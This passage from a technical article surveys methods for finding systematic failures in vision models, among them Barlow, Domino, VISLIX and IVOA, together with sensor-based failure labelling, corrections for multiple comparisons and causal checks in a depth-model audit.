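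Clustering only the errors also leaves out the comparison with all the images that defines a slice. If 30% of the errors show a head turned to the right, that is little evidence of a weakness when 30% of all the images do too. DBSCAN can also discard the rarest conditions. One of SAFE's clusters contained ten images of an eye in an unusual position, and with a minimum cluster size of eleven, DBSCAN would have treated all ten as noise.

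### A tree for low sun and pale vehicles

Barlow, a method from Microsoft Research, compares errors with correct outputs. Singla, Nushi and colleagues, in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, define two numbers for a group C:

error rate = errors in C / inputs in C

error coverage = errors in C / all errors.

Barlow takes its features from a separate "robust" network, one that learned to give the right answer even after someone has made small, deliberate changes to the pixels. People find the features of such networks easier to interpret. The method treats each class separately, and has four steps:

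1. Record the robust network's features for every image, and mark whether the model under test was right.
2. Keep the 20 features with the highest mutual information with the errors, which measures how much a feature's value reduces the uncertainty about whether the model is wrong.
3. Build a decision tree, at most three splits deep, that separates errors from correct outputs.
4. Report each path through the tree whose coverage exceeds a threshold τ and whose error rate is at least δ above the overall rate. Singla and colleagues used τ = 20% and δ = 10 points in their tests.

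Suppose that for the 10,000 vehicles, the tree splits first on a feature for low sun and then on one for pale vehicles.

| Group | Vehicles | Missed | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 100% |
| No low sun | 9,000 | 340 | 3.8% | 68% |
| Low sun, vehicle not pale | 800 | 40 | 5% | 8% |
| Low sun, pale vehicle | 200 | 120 | 60% | 24% |

Only the last group passes both thresholds. Low sun has an error rate of 16%, but nearly all of the excess errors come from pale vehicles, and darker vehicles in low sun are no harder to detect than average. Ranking single features by error rate would have identified only low sun as the problem. The tree contains only feature numbers and cut-offs, so a person still has to look at the images to describe the group as "low sun" and "pale".

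In a real example, a standard image classifier failed on 31% of the purses in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It failed on 42% of the purse images with feature 1456 below 0.36, and these accounted for 64% of the purse errors. The images with the highest values of the feature showed buckles, so the classifier apparently had trouble with purses that lacked one. Barlow can thus find failures that occur when something is missing, which is useful for conditions such as blank walls.

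The coverage threshold makes rare conditions harder to find, however. If the dataset had only 20 pale vehicles in low sun and the detector missed 18, the error rate would be 90% but the coverage only 3.6%, and Barlow would not report the group. A developer looking for edge cases has to set τ much lower, which also admits more groups whose error rates are high only by chance.

### Domino's mixture model

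Domino avoids hard cut-offs on single features. It embeds each image with CLIP and assumes that the data come from a number of overlapping groups. Each group j has its own bell-shaped cloud of embeddings z, its own mix of true labels y and its own mix of predictions ŷ. Domino fits the groups by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

where i runs over the images and γ sets how much the labels and predictions count against appearance. Suppose a truck that the detector missed looks twice as typical of group A as of group B, and the groups are equally large. In group A, 10% of the predictions are "no vehicle", and in group B, 80% are. With γ = 0, the truck most likely belongs to A. With γ = 1, the scores are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for A and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for B, so it joins the other missed vehicles.

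Domino returns the groups in which labels and predictions differ most, and describes each in words. It averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of the class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of missed trucks would probably be "truck".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the problems by making one kind of image rare in the training data, adding wrong labels, or making a property such as a chest tube appear with the correct answer so often that the model might rely on it. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and its top phrase named the slice exactly in about 35% of cases.

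For models the group had trained on photographs, precision among the top ten images was nearly 15 points higher with embeddings from CLIP, or from a general-purpose model trained without text, than with those from the tested model's own last layer. The gap was much smaller when the tested model relied on a misleading property, presumably because a model has to represent a property to use it. These results fit the earlier argument for taking features from a different model.

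The groups that Domino returns are also not always slices. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) ran it on a classifier applied to CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photos. The error rate was 5.6% overall and 62% in the top group, but only 5.0% in the third. The descriptions included "a photo of a tennis person" and "judy garland photo of a person", which give an engineer little to act on.

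### Whether people name the right condition

Developers act on a group's description, for example by collecting more images of snow, so the description has to be right. In Barlow's own user study, ten of 14 machine learning practitioners could describe the features in both of the examples they saw, but Singla and colleagues did not check whether the model failed where the practitioners thought it did.

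Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) made that check in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and grouped its misses for five classes, including trains, skis and broccoli. They compared groups from Domino, groups from PlaneSpot (which clusters the model's activations together with its confidence) and random sets of errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, 20 images at a time, and wrote down where they thought the model did worse. The researchers then retrieved images that matched each description and counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy for the class.

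| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. PlaneSpot's groups were just as coherent as Domino's, but coherence did not predict correctness. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the hypotheses from the two algorithms.

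The likely reason is that these algorithms select for errors. Suppose a detector fails on 5% of 1,000 snowy images, the same rate as elsewhere. That is 50 failures, and an algorithm that favours errors can easily return a group of 15 failures and five successes. Anyone who inspects the group sees snowy images with a 75% error rate, even though snow does not affect how often the detector fails.

The three students who looked at each group also often disagreed about what they saw. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups the algorithms produced, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

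The percentages depend partly on how the researchers found matching images, because they used CLIP, which tends to rank clear, typical pictures first. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of CLIP's top 100 images but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues compensated by choosing the comparison images in the same way, and Domino stayed ahead under the other methods they tried. They drew the matching images from the collection the algorithms had already searched, so the check was not fully independent. They also left out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each, which may have removed the rarest conditions.

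### Many objects in one image

A detector can find 15 cars in a street scene and miss one. Marking the whole image as an error treats everything in it as part of the error, and a whole-image embedding mostly describes the background, as in the search for tyres. Methods for detectors therefore need to group individual objects rather than whole images.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a tool developed partly at Bosch, embeds each missed object or false alarm once by itself and once in a window twice as large, then joins the two embeddings to keep information about the surroundings. In one example, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the larger window showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. VISLIX compresses each joined embedding to ten numbers, finds dense clusters among the errors, and then adds nearby correct detections so that it can calculate precision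 and recall. It found 13 groups for a car detector and 24 for a person detector. In a group of scenes with motorcycles, the car detector's precision was 0.12, compared with about 0.80 overall.

Yan and colleagues designed VISLIX partly because Johnson and colleagues had recommended letting people test their hypotheses immediately. Users can create a new group by typing a description or marking an area on a map of the errors. One of six driving-industry experts who tried VISLIX suspected that snow was a problem and searched for cars in snow. The resulting group had five false alarms and eight missed cars, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27.

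Those figures imply only three correct detections, and the test is weak because the search compares the query with written explanations of the errors, which correct detections don't have. A car that the detector found in snow counts only if its embedding lies close to one of the errors. The expert also set the similarity threshold by hand. A fair test would gather every car in snow and count how many the detector missed.

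The language models that write VISLIX's explanations also make mistakes. For one group, they concluded that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when it had more probably found only the visible part of a dog lying among them. Two experts found the explanations superficial. The groups still helped improve the person detector. After the experts picked eight groups of its errors, one more round of training on similar images raised its mean average precision from 0.754 to about 0.785, while another round on the original data lowered it to 0.727. Yan and colleagues did not compare this with retraining on eight random groups, which would have been a stricter test.

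Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, build coherence directly into the search. Their method still works on whole images but accepts any numerical loss, so it can analyse detectors as well as classifiers. It links each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, with qᵢⱼ = 1 if image j is among the neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a group is the number of links inside it divided by the number of images. The program gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

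Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on image i, and the weights may add up to at most a chosen share of the dataset. Suppose there is room for three images. Three unrelated errors with a loss of 1 each score 3. Three images with a loss of 0.8 each that are all neighbours of one another have six links, so with λ = 0.2 they score 2.4 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6, and the program prefers them.

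On a public set of 886 test problems derived from Domino's, the method's precision among the top ten images was 47% to 61%, depending on the type of slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. Yu and colleagues also analysed a detector trained on BDD100K, a large driving dataset. Its average precision on pedestrians was 71.4 overall but 53.8 in the group the method found. For traffic lights, it was 69.2 overall and 57.3 in the corresponding group. The sample images from both groups were all taken at night, while the images with the highest losses showed no obvious pattern.

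Night is a common condition that any engineer would have checked. The method may do less well on rare conditions because the developer fixes the size of the group in advance. If the group must contain 500 images and only 30 images show glare, the program fills the other 470 places with images that don't.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reverses the order and starts with descriptions. It uses a language model to list conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others based on captions of objects in the dataset. A vision-language model checks whether each description fits each object. The relative weight it gives "yes" over "no" becomes a score between 0 and 1. A program then tests whether the error rate rises with the score among objects that score above 0.5. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent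 trend.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, GESD, from about 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the errors of several detectors and a segmentation model and defined 42 slices, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. Annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the objects that belonged to each slice. On the detection slices, an average of 73% of the method's top ten objects were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2, which tags objects and searches for tag combinations with many errors. An older clustering method, which the group adapted to detectors, reached 28%.

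The benchmark is easier than real use in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer. This removed the scattered errors that can make a condition seem to cause failures when it doesn't. The benchmark may also favour conditions that are easy to guess. Descriptions from the language model's general knowledge reached 62% on their own, while those from the dataset reached only 21%. Experts and a language model are likely to think of similar conditions, so the result provides little evidence about conditions that would surprise both.

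The descriptions appear to be useful for fixing the errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight in training to images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person", the detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary further training on bicycle images raised it to 28.6.

### Bad groups that arise by chance

All these programs examine many groups and report the worst, which will look bad by chance even when the detector has no particular weakness. Suppose a detector has a 5% error rate under every condition, and a program examines 1,000 groups of 20 images each. Each group has about a 1.6% chance of containing four or more errors, so around 16 groups will have an error rate of 20% or higher. A person shown these 16 groups will probably find something that the images in each have in common.

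The remedy is to split the labelled data before the search. The developer uses one part to find groups and write a description or rule for each, then applies the rule to the other part, counting correct outputs as well as errors. A group passes if it has four or more errors among 20 new images. If the 16 groups arose by chance, each again has a 1.6% chance of passing, so on average about 0.25 of the 16 will pass. A real slice with an error rate of 50% will almost always pass.

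A slice with a less elevated error rate may fail this check. If its true error rate is 20%, four times the average, the chance of seeing at least four errors in 20 new images is only 59%. Failing the check on a small number of images therefore doesn't rule out a problem with that condition.

The two parts must come from different drives, so that frames of the same missed truck don't end up in both. The developer also has to leave the second part alone until the rules are final, because adjusting a description after each check means searching the held-out data too. Eyuboglu and colleagues followed this design, fitting Domino on one set of images and scoring it on another. Singla and colleagues searched ImageNet's training images because there were 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. That gave Barlow more errors to work with, but a model's errors on images it has trained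 on may differ from its errors on new ones.

A statistical correction helps when many groups reach the final check. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags on the GESD benchmark. If none of them had a real effect, about 183 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × i/m, where i is its position in the list. It accepts the group with that p-value and all the groups before it, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries to about 5% if the tests are independent. With 3,666 tests, the threshold is about 0.00001 if only one group passes, but about 0.001 for the hundredth group if 100 pass.

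GH-ESD's trend check can accept a description by chance, because it fits a line to the errors in many overlapping windows of objects and keeps the steepest slope. It accepts the description if that slope exceeds 0.2. A window may contain as few as five objects. If their scores are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector happens to fail on only the last two, the slope is 30. Wider windows make this less likely. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring a statistically significant rank correlation, which did about as well (an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77) and remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

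Holding out data is hardest for rare conditions because they have so few examples. If a dataset contains 12 pale trucks in low sun, splitting them in half leaves six for the check. Even if the detector misses half of all such trucks, there is an 11% chance that it misses at most one of the six. The developer can get more examples by searching unlabelled recordings for the condition and labelling the matches. The search has to cover all pale trucks in low sun, whether or not the detector found them, because a filter trained only on the missed trucks would inflate the measured error rate.

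## Using a second sensor to label failures

People can't label distance errors by hand, but a robot can collect the labels if it carries an accurate depth sensor for a while. A program compares the camera's distance estimate with the sensor's measurement of the same spot and records whether they agree. A second network learns to predict from the image alone whether they will agree, so robots without the sensor can use the network.

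*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to predict when a drone's vision would fail, but the network gave one score for the whole image. *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) predicted where in the image the failure would occur and what kind it would be.

### How IVOA labels image patches

Rabiee and Biswas used a joystick to drive a small wheeled robot with two cameras for stereo vision and a Kinect, a depth sensor that uses infrared light. The stereo program they tested, JPP-C, calculates where a point in space would appear in the left and right images. If the two places look alike, it reports an object at that point.

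The labelling has four steps:

1. Lay a grid of points over the ground in front of the robot.
2. For each point, use the stereo program to decide whether the ground within 10 centimetres is clear.
3. Make the same decision from the Kinect's depth image.
4. Find where the point appears in the left camera's image, cut out a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, and label it according to the two decisions.

| | Kinect: clear | Kinect: obstacle |
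|---|---|---|
| **Stereo: clear** | Correct clearance | Missed obstacle |
| **Stereo: obstacle** | False obstacle | Correct detection |

The procedure compares single points on the ground, not routes, so it also records errors in places where the robot had no reason to go. Rabiee and Biswas nevertheless describe it as comparing the plans that the two sensors lead to.

The dataset contains about 6 million patches from 120,000 frames, collected over 1.4 kilometres. The indoor runs covered several buildings with different tiles and carpets, and the outdoor runs covered asphalt, concrete and tile, both wet and dry. Training and testing used separate runs.

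The failure predictor is a standard image classification network that gives each patch four probabilities, one per label. It processes every patch 20 times, each time with a random half of the units in two layers switched off. If the probabilities vary a lot between passes, the prediction is uncertain.

The predictor caught a large share of the failures in both the indoor and outdoor tests and identified their type. Its accuracy over the whole test set, averaged across the four labels, was about 90%, and it rose to more than 96% when Rabiee and Biswas dropped the most uncertain 30% of patches. This average gives each label equal weight, however rare, so it doesn't show how many of the warnings were false.

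They also trained a predictor for a different stereo program, ELAS, which matches every pixel. In one scene, both programs mistook a reflection on a tiled floor for a hole in the ground. JPP-C also missed a wall without texture, the usual problem for stereo, while ELAS detected it. The two predictors correctly predicted all three failures and ELAS's success on the wall. A ranking by rarity could not show that the same wall makes one program fail but not the other.

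### Dark edges, reflections and glare

Rabiee and Biswas then used the predictor to look for causes. They took the patches where it predicted a failure, kept the half with the most confident predictions, and recorded the 256 activations of a late layer as an embedding for each patch. A two-dimensional plot of these embeddings suggested two groups, so they ran a clustering algorithm set to find two clusters. One cluster contained patches with reflections and glare, and the other contained patches with dark edges at the foot of walls. Rabiee and Biswas (2023) present the same two clusters as the main sources of error in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, a broader account of the method.

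JPP-C is a geometric program, not a neural network, so it has no activations to search, but the predictor does. A general-purpose model's embeddings mostly reflect how similar two images look, whereas the predictor learned from measured errors, so its activations have to represent whatever in a patch goes along with a wrong distance. Each patch covers a small area, so a person who opens a cluster can see the surface where the error occurred and go and inspect it.

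The evidence for these two causes is fairly weak. The clusters contain predicted failures rather than confirmed ones, and the algorithm would have returned two clusters for any data. Rabiee and Biswas don't report what share of the actual errors each condition accounts for. They also don't label the sources of error or measure how well the clusters match them, and leave both to future work. The clusters also can't show whether the edges cause errors because they are dark, because they are uniform or because they lie where the wall meets the floor.

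Hatfalvi (2022), in *Introspective Perception through Identifying Blur, Light Direction, and Angle-of-View*, objects that such predictors reveal the cause of a failure only when someone later inspects the flagged images. If a robot could identify the cause at the time, it could slow down for motion blur or turn on a light in a dark room. Hatfalvi's system therefore has separate parts for blur, light direction and viewing angle, but this only works for causes listed in advance.

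### False alarms from a learned depth model

The 2023 study also tested the method on GA-Net, a neural network for stereo depth, in a simulated city where the true distances are known. A pixel counted as a failure if its depth was wrong by more than a metre. The predictor had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.87. Each figure appears to be the average of a score for failing pixels and a score for correct pixels, because a method that flagged almost nothing still had a recall of 0.50.

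The published scores imply that about 2.5% of pixels failed. The predictor flagged roughly 80% of them, and about 27% of the pixels it flagged were real failures. The main alternative was to run three copies of GA-Net and measure how much they disagreed. This method flagged about 74% of the failures, and about 34% of the pixels it flagged were real failures. The predictor was much faster, taking 17 milliseconds per image compared with 245.

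### When the second sensor is wrong

All of these labels assume that the reference is right, and on glass it often isn't. *GlassGuard* (2026) explains that laser light can pass through a pane, bounce off it like a mirror or return too weakly to register, so lidar can miss panes and record "ghost" points where nothing exists. According to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), lidar detects glass reliably only from close up and nearly head-on. Ghost points are also hard to filter out on a moving robot. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) notes that older filters compare a ghost with the real object it mirrors, and the robot's lidar rarely has both in view at once.

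The worst case is a surface that both sensors miss. Suppose a robot passes 100 glass doors. The camera misses 60 and the lidar misses 70, including 50 that both miss. The program labels those 50 as correct clearances and only the camera's other ten misses as missed obstacles. The camera alone detects another 20 doors, and the program labels these as false obstacles. A predictor trained on these labels would learn that glass doors are mostly safe to drive through.

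Lidar is an imperfect substitute for human labels, even on ordinary roads. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recordings and checked both against human labels. Of 187,544 objects in the nuScenes driving dataset, both detectors found 37.8%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. From these figures, we can calculate what would happen if a developer had no human labels and treated the lidar detector's output as correct.

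| Objects | Camera's misses that lidar would reveal | Camera's correct detections that lidar would contradict |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 19% |
| Cars | 46% | 9% |
| Pedestrians | 36% | 33% |
| Traffic cones | 27% | 36% |
| Within 10 m | 72% | 13% |
| Beyond 50 m | 24% | 17% |

For traffic cones, the labels would be close to useless. Cones are small, so few laser pulses hit them, and the camera is often the better sensor. At close range, raw lidar distances should work better than a lidar detector, which has to place a box around an object as well as register that something is there. But the comparison suggests that lidar is a good reference for large or nearby objects and a poor one for small, distant debris.

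Readings from two sensors can also conflict when both are accurate. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a study of six companies and four research institutes, lists poor synchronisation and misalignment between sensors among the recurring sources of bad labels. If a car is travelling at 20 metres a second and its lidar measures 50 milliseconds after its camera, a parked vehicle appears a metre out of place.

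A cautious developer can treat disagreements between sensors as candidates for review. One module of the driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) looks for camera detections with too little lidar support and for clusters of lidar points that match no detection. It does not treat an invalid lidar reading as evidence of empty space. Once a disagreement has recurred often enough within a time window, a vision-language model can check the image and keep the object, drop it or leave the question open. These steps remove many chance disagreements, but they do not find glass doors that both sensors miss.

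Ultrasonic, polarisation and thermal sensors can all detect glass, but they add hardware and are often slower or less detailed. Radar is a less suitable reference for shape. *4D-CAAL* (2026) describes radar returns as so sparse and ambiguous that people can hardly make out objects in them, and developers use cameras and lidar to label radar data rather than the reverse. Indoors, the camera can even be the better source of depth. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) fills gaps in a depth sensor's output with estimates from a single-camera model.

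### Later frames and collisions as references

A camera can also check itself over time. A pale truck that is hard to detect at 80 metres may be obvious at 15, and a program that knows how the car moved can work out where the truck must have been in the earlier images. Rabiee and Biswas applied a similar check to visual SLAM, in which a robot maps its surroundings and tracks its own position by following points from frame to frame. For each point, they computed the error

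e = |u − π(T, P)|,

where u is the pixel at which the program found the point in the current frame, P is the point's position in space relative to the camera in an earlier frame, T is the camera's estimated movement between the two frames, and π calculates the pixel where P should appear in the current frame. The program refines P with the frames that follow the earlier one, so P should be more accurate than a first estimate. A large e means that the program had followed the point badly. Points on the robot's own shadow are typical, because the shadow moves along with the robot.

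A network learned to predict e from the image, and the SLAM program then gave less weight to points with a high predicted error. On more than 7 kilometres of campus driving, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres. On KITTI, a public driving dataset with few difficult scenes, the average position error stayed the same. Training still used the robot's lidar to check the camera's estimate of its own motion.

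Two runs in simulation got worse because, during fast turns, the program rejected unreliable points and found too few others to replace them. The failure predictions were accurate enough to improve the SLAM program's results overall, but even a correct prediction doesn't help when the robot has no better points to use.

Tesla has patented a related method, which compares newer, clearer images with older ones to refine the labels for training, according to Nebula's *Tesla patents method to improve car camera training data using later images*. *Sparse3DTrack* (2026) starts from a few human labels and carries them forward and backward through a video. Some objects remain unlabelled, and a model trained on such data learns to treat them as background. The method therefore finds regions that may contain unlabelled objects and reduces the penalty for detecting something there. However, later frames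 help only if the view improves, so comparing frames will not reveal that a system missed a glass door that stays invisible until the robot hits it.

When both sensors miss an obstacle, the collision itself can serve as the label. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) collected collisions of a camera-guided robot in a simulated office and grouped the images that led up to them. The groups included featureless walls, glass doors, thin protruding objects and gaps that the robot had misjudged. Researchers had earlier identified several of these by hand. However, few developers would want to collect many collisions outside a simulator.

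### Conditions and cameras missing from the training runs

Automatic labelling takes little effort per example, but the robot still has to encounter the condition. IVOA's 120,000 frames amount to about 67 minutes at 30 frames a second. A condition that occurs once every ten hours on average has about an 11% chance of appearing in that time. Rabiee and Biswas argue that small errors are much more common than serious failures and often have the same source. Their robot frequently misjudged points on its shadow without losing track of its position, and learning from these cases helped it when the shadow filled most of the view. This works for conditions that also occur in mild forms, but not for an obstacle that the robot has never encountered.

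The second sensor can also be unusable in the conditions researchers want to study. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so Rabiee and Biswas could train outdoors only when there was little sun. Their glare cluster therefore provides little evidence about driving towards a low sun. They recommend lidar as the ideal reference, partly because it works in more kinds of weather.

A predictor may also lose accuracy on another robot, because a different lens, exposure setting or mounting height changes how failures look in the image. Cao and colleagues found that a program trained on nuScenes to predict which detector would find an object kept 90% to 91% of its score on two datasets with other cameras and lidars. But its inputs were properties such as the object's distance, size and number of lidar points, not images, and included nothing about lighting or weather. In the simulated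 tests of GA-Net, the image-based predictor's F1 score fell only from 0.69 to 0.65 in a new neighbourhood, but the cameras were the same.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉开始训练卡车版FSD* (2026) that some FSD features reached Tesla's Cybertruck late because the company had never had a vehicle with cameras at that height. The same report describes a Tesla Semi truck in California carrying "ground truth validation" equipment, which Tesla usually fits to new models before launch.

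## Checking whether the supposed cause is the real one

The name given to a group of failures can describe them accurately without identifying their cause, because conditions tend to occur together. Suppose a detector misses 20% of vehicles in low sun and 5% of the others, but most of the low-sun recordings come from a straight motorway running west, where most vehicles are far away.

| | Near vehicles missed | Distant vehicles missed | All vehicles missed |
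|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 8 of 200 (4%) | 192 of 800 (24%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Other light | 380 of 9,500 (4%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) |

At a given distance, the detector does equally well in both kinds of light, so distance explains the whole difference. "Low sun" is still an error slice, and a check on new drives along the same motorway would confirm it. But a developer who collected thousands of low-sun pictures might not fix the problem, and Johnson and colleagues warn that training on the wrong group can even make a model worse on other groups.

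Splitting the data by distance works here only because someone recorded the distance. To rule out causes that nobody recorded, the developer has to change the suspected condition and keep everything else the same. Before that, the developer should check that the name describes the images, using annotations or human raters that had no part in choosing it.

### An audit of depth-model failures

*Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) applied all these checks to eight models that estimate depth from a single image, using indoor scenes. The researchers set most of their rules before they saw the results.

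They first scaled each model's predictions to fit the measured depths. A pixel failed if

max(p/d, d/p) > 1.25,

where p is the predicted depth and d the measured one. A wall 4 metres away fails if the model places it beyond 5 metres or nearer than 3.2. Neighbouring failing pixels form a region, and regions of fewer than 25 pixels don't count. Depth Anything V2 Small, the smallest of the three versions tested, failed on 2.7% of the pixels in an average image. It had 6,325 failure regions in the 654 test images of NYU Depth V2, a collection of indoor photographs with sensor depth.

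A small program then gave each region a likely cause. For each label, it computed

r = σ(w · z + b) / τ,

where z holds up to three measurements of the region, w and b are fitted weights, σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and τ is a threshold. The label with the highest r wins, and if none reaches 1, the program abstains. The measurements for "textureless" are the strength of brightness changes, the local contrast and the strength of corners. A region with average values gets r = 0.56. If its brightness changes are two standard deviations weaker than average and its corners one, r rises to 2.6.

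"Poor lighting" is an exception. Ali and colleagues set its rule by hand because none of the datasets marks badly lit areas, which they would have needed to fit weights. An earlier version of their project used hand-set rules for every label, and these agreed with a human rater on only 36% of 50 regions.

They checked the other labels against annotations of objects and surfaces. For example, a region counted as textureless if at least 30% of its pixels lay on walls or ceilings. They used NYU, the synthetic scenes of Hypersim, and the laser-scanned rooms of iBims-1. Five people also chose a cause for each of 300 NYU regions without seeing the program's answer.

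| Label | Regions | AUROC, NYU | AUROC, Hypersim | AUROC, iBims-1 | Raters agreed with the label | Raters' overall use of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object boundary | 3,015 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 28% | 21% |
| Thin object | 965 | 0.73 | 0.81 | – | 25% | 33% |
| Poor lighting | 744 | – | – | – | 12% | 5% |
| Textureless | 468 | 0.58 | 0.50 | – | 50% | 23% |
| Reflection | 212 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 3% | 10% |

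The boundary label did best against annotations, but one of its measurements, the share of pixels on a depth edge, reached 0.85 on NYU by itself. When Ali and colleagues excused a pixel if any prediction within two pixels of it was right, only 34% of the failing pixels in boundary regions still counted as failures. The other 66% could come from the model drawing an edge slightly out of place, or from a slight misalignment between the camera and the depth sensor.

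The reflection label worked for the wrong reason. Its largest weight was on missing depth-sensor readings, which are common near mirrors and windows. Hypersim's depths are computed and have no such gaps, and none of its 3,279 regions received the label. The program had learned where the depth sensor fails to return readings, which matters to anyone who uses a second sensor to label failures.

### Plain surfaces and the raters

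The 468 regions labeled textureless contain 65.2% of the pixels in all the failure regions. This label also had the largest share for each of the eight models on NYU and on DIODE, a laser-scanned dataset. A developer who saw only these shares would conclude that plain surfaces are the main problem.

When checked against annotations, though, the label did little better than guessing, and walls and ceilings failed less than half as often as other annotated surfaces. But the raters agreed with the label on half of the regions that received it, about twice their overall rate for that cause. Ali and colleagues suspect that the annotations are at fault, since walls and ceilings are a crude stand-in for plain surfaces. Some walls are covered in posters, for example, while other surfaces, such as cupboard doors, can be blank. The failure rate of all walls is also a poor guide to how often the few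 that fill the frame fail.

The raters are an uncertain reference too. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The program matched the raters' consensus on 22% of regions, when about 18% would be expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.05. On the regions it labelled, always giving the raters' most common answer would have done better than the program, with 33% against 25%. But the raters often disagreed among themselves. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the five were authors of the study, and the two outsiders took about four seconds per region. Among the three most consistent raters, agreement rose to 0.48, but the program's kappa was still only 0.04, so careless rating probably isn't the whole explanation.

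Even perfect agreement would not have shown why the model failed. A rater who sees a blank wall and answers "textureless" may be describing it accurately, but the model may have failed because the wall was dark.

### Edits and retraining in the audit

To test the supposed causes, Ali and colleagues edited the images and ran Depth Anything V2 Small again. They paired each labelled region with a control region of similar size, depth and starting error that did not have the label, and made the same edit to both. If the label names the real cause, an edit that reduces this cause should lower the error more in the labelled region than in the control. The table gives the change in average relative depth error, where −0.01 means the error fell by one percentage point.

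| Edit | Label tested | Labelled regions | Controls | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input enlarged 1.5 times | Object boundary | −0.0151 | −0.0060 | −0.009 (−0.016 to −0.004) |
| Input enlarged 1.5 times | Thin object | −0.0115 | −0.0076 | −0.004 (−0.011 to +0.003) |
| Brightened | Poor lighting | −0.0159 | −0.0085 | −0.007 (−0.020 to +0.007) |
| Texture added | Textureless | −0.0181 | −0.0326 | +0.014 (−0.019 to +0.050) |

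Without controls, all four edits would have looked like successes. Adding texture reduced the error by 1.8 points in textureless regions, but by 3.3 points in the control regions. One likely reason is that all these regions were chosen for their large errors, and almost any change to the input tends to reduce an unusually large error.

Only the boundary test gave a reliable result. That result is weaker than its interval suggests, because Ali and colleagues changed the controls after finding nothing with an earlier version of the test.

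The failed tests don't rule out the other causes, since an edit may not remove what it is meant to remove. Brightening a dark image, for example, multiplies the noise along with the signal, so a model that fails because too few photons reached the sensor would still fail. In a separate test on Hypersim, the researchers removed the shiny component of the light from the rendered images, and the error fell more in regions that had contained more of it. Reflections therefore seem to cause depth errors, even though the reflection label did not capture them.

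Finally, Ali and colleagues tested whether the labels help to repair the model. They retrained part of it, weighting the pixels in regions with a chosen label so that they made up 20% of the training loss. As a control, they moved the same region shapes to other images, where the shapes covered arbitrary pixels. In the table, the boundary column shows the models retrained with emphasis on boundary regions, and the other column shows those retrained with emphasis on textureless regions. The entries are relative depth errors on annotated test pixels.

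| Training | Object boundaries | Walls and ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.1136 | 0.0474 |
| Ordinary retraining | 0.0926 | 0.0437 |
| Extra weight on labelled regions | 0.1131 | 0.0480 |
| Extra weight on the moved shapes | 0.0932 | 0.0441 |
| Extra weight on all failure regions | 0.0950 | 0.0466 |

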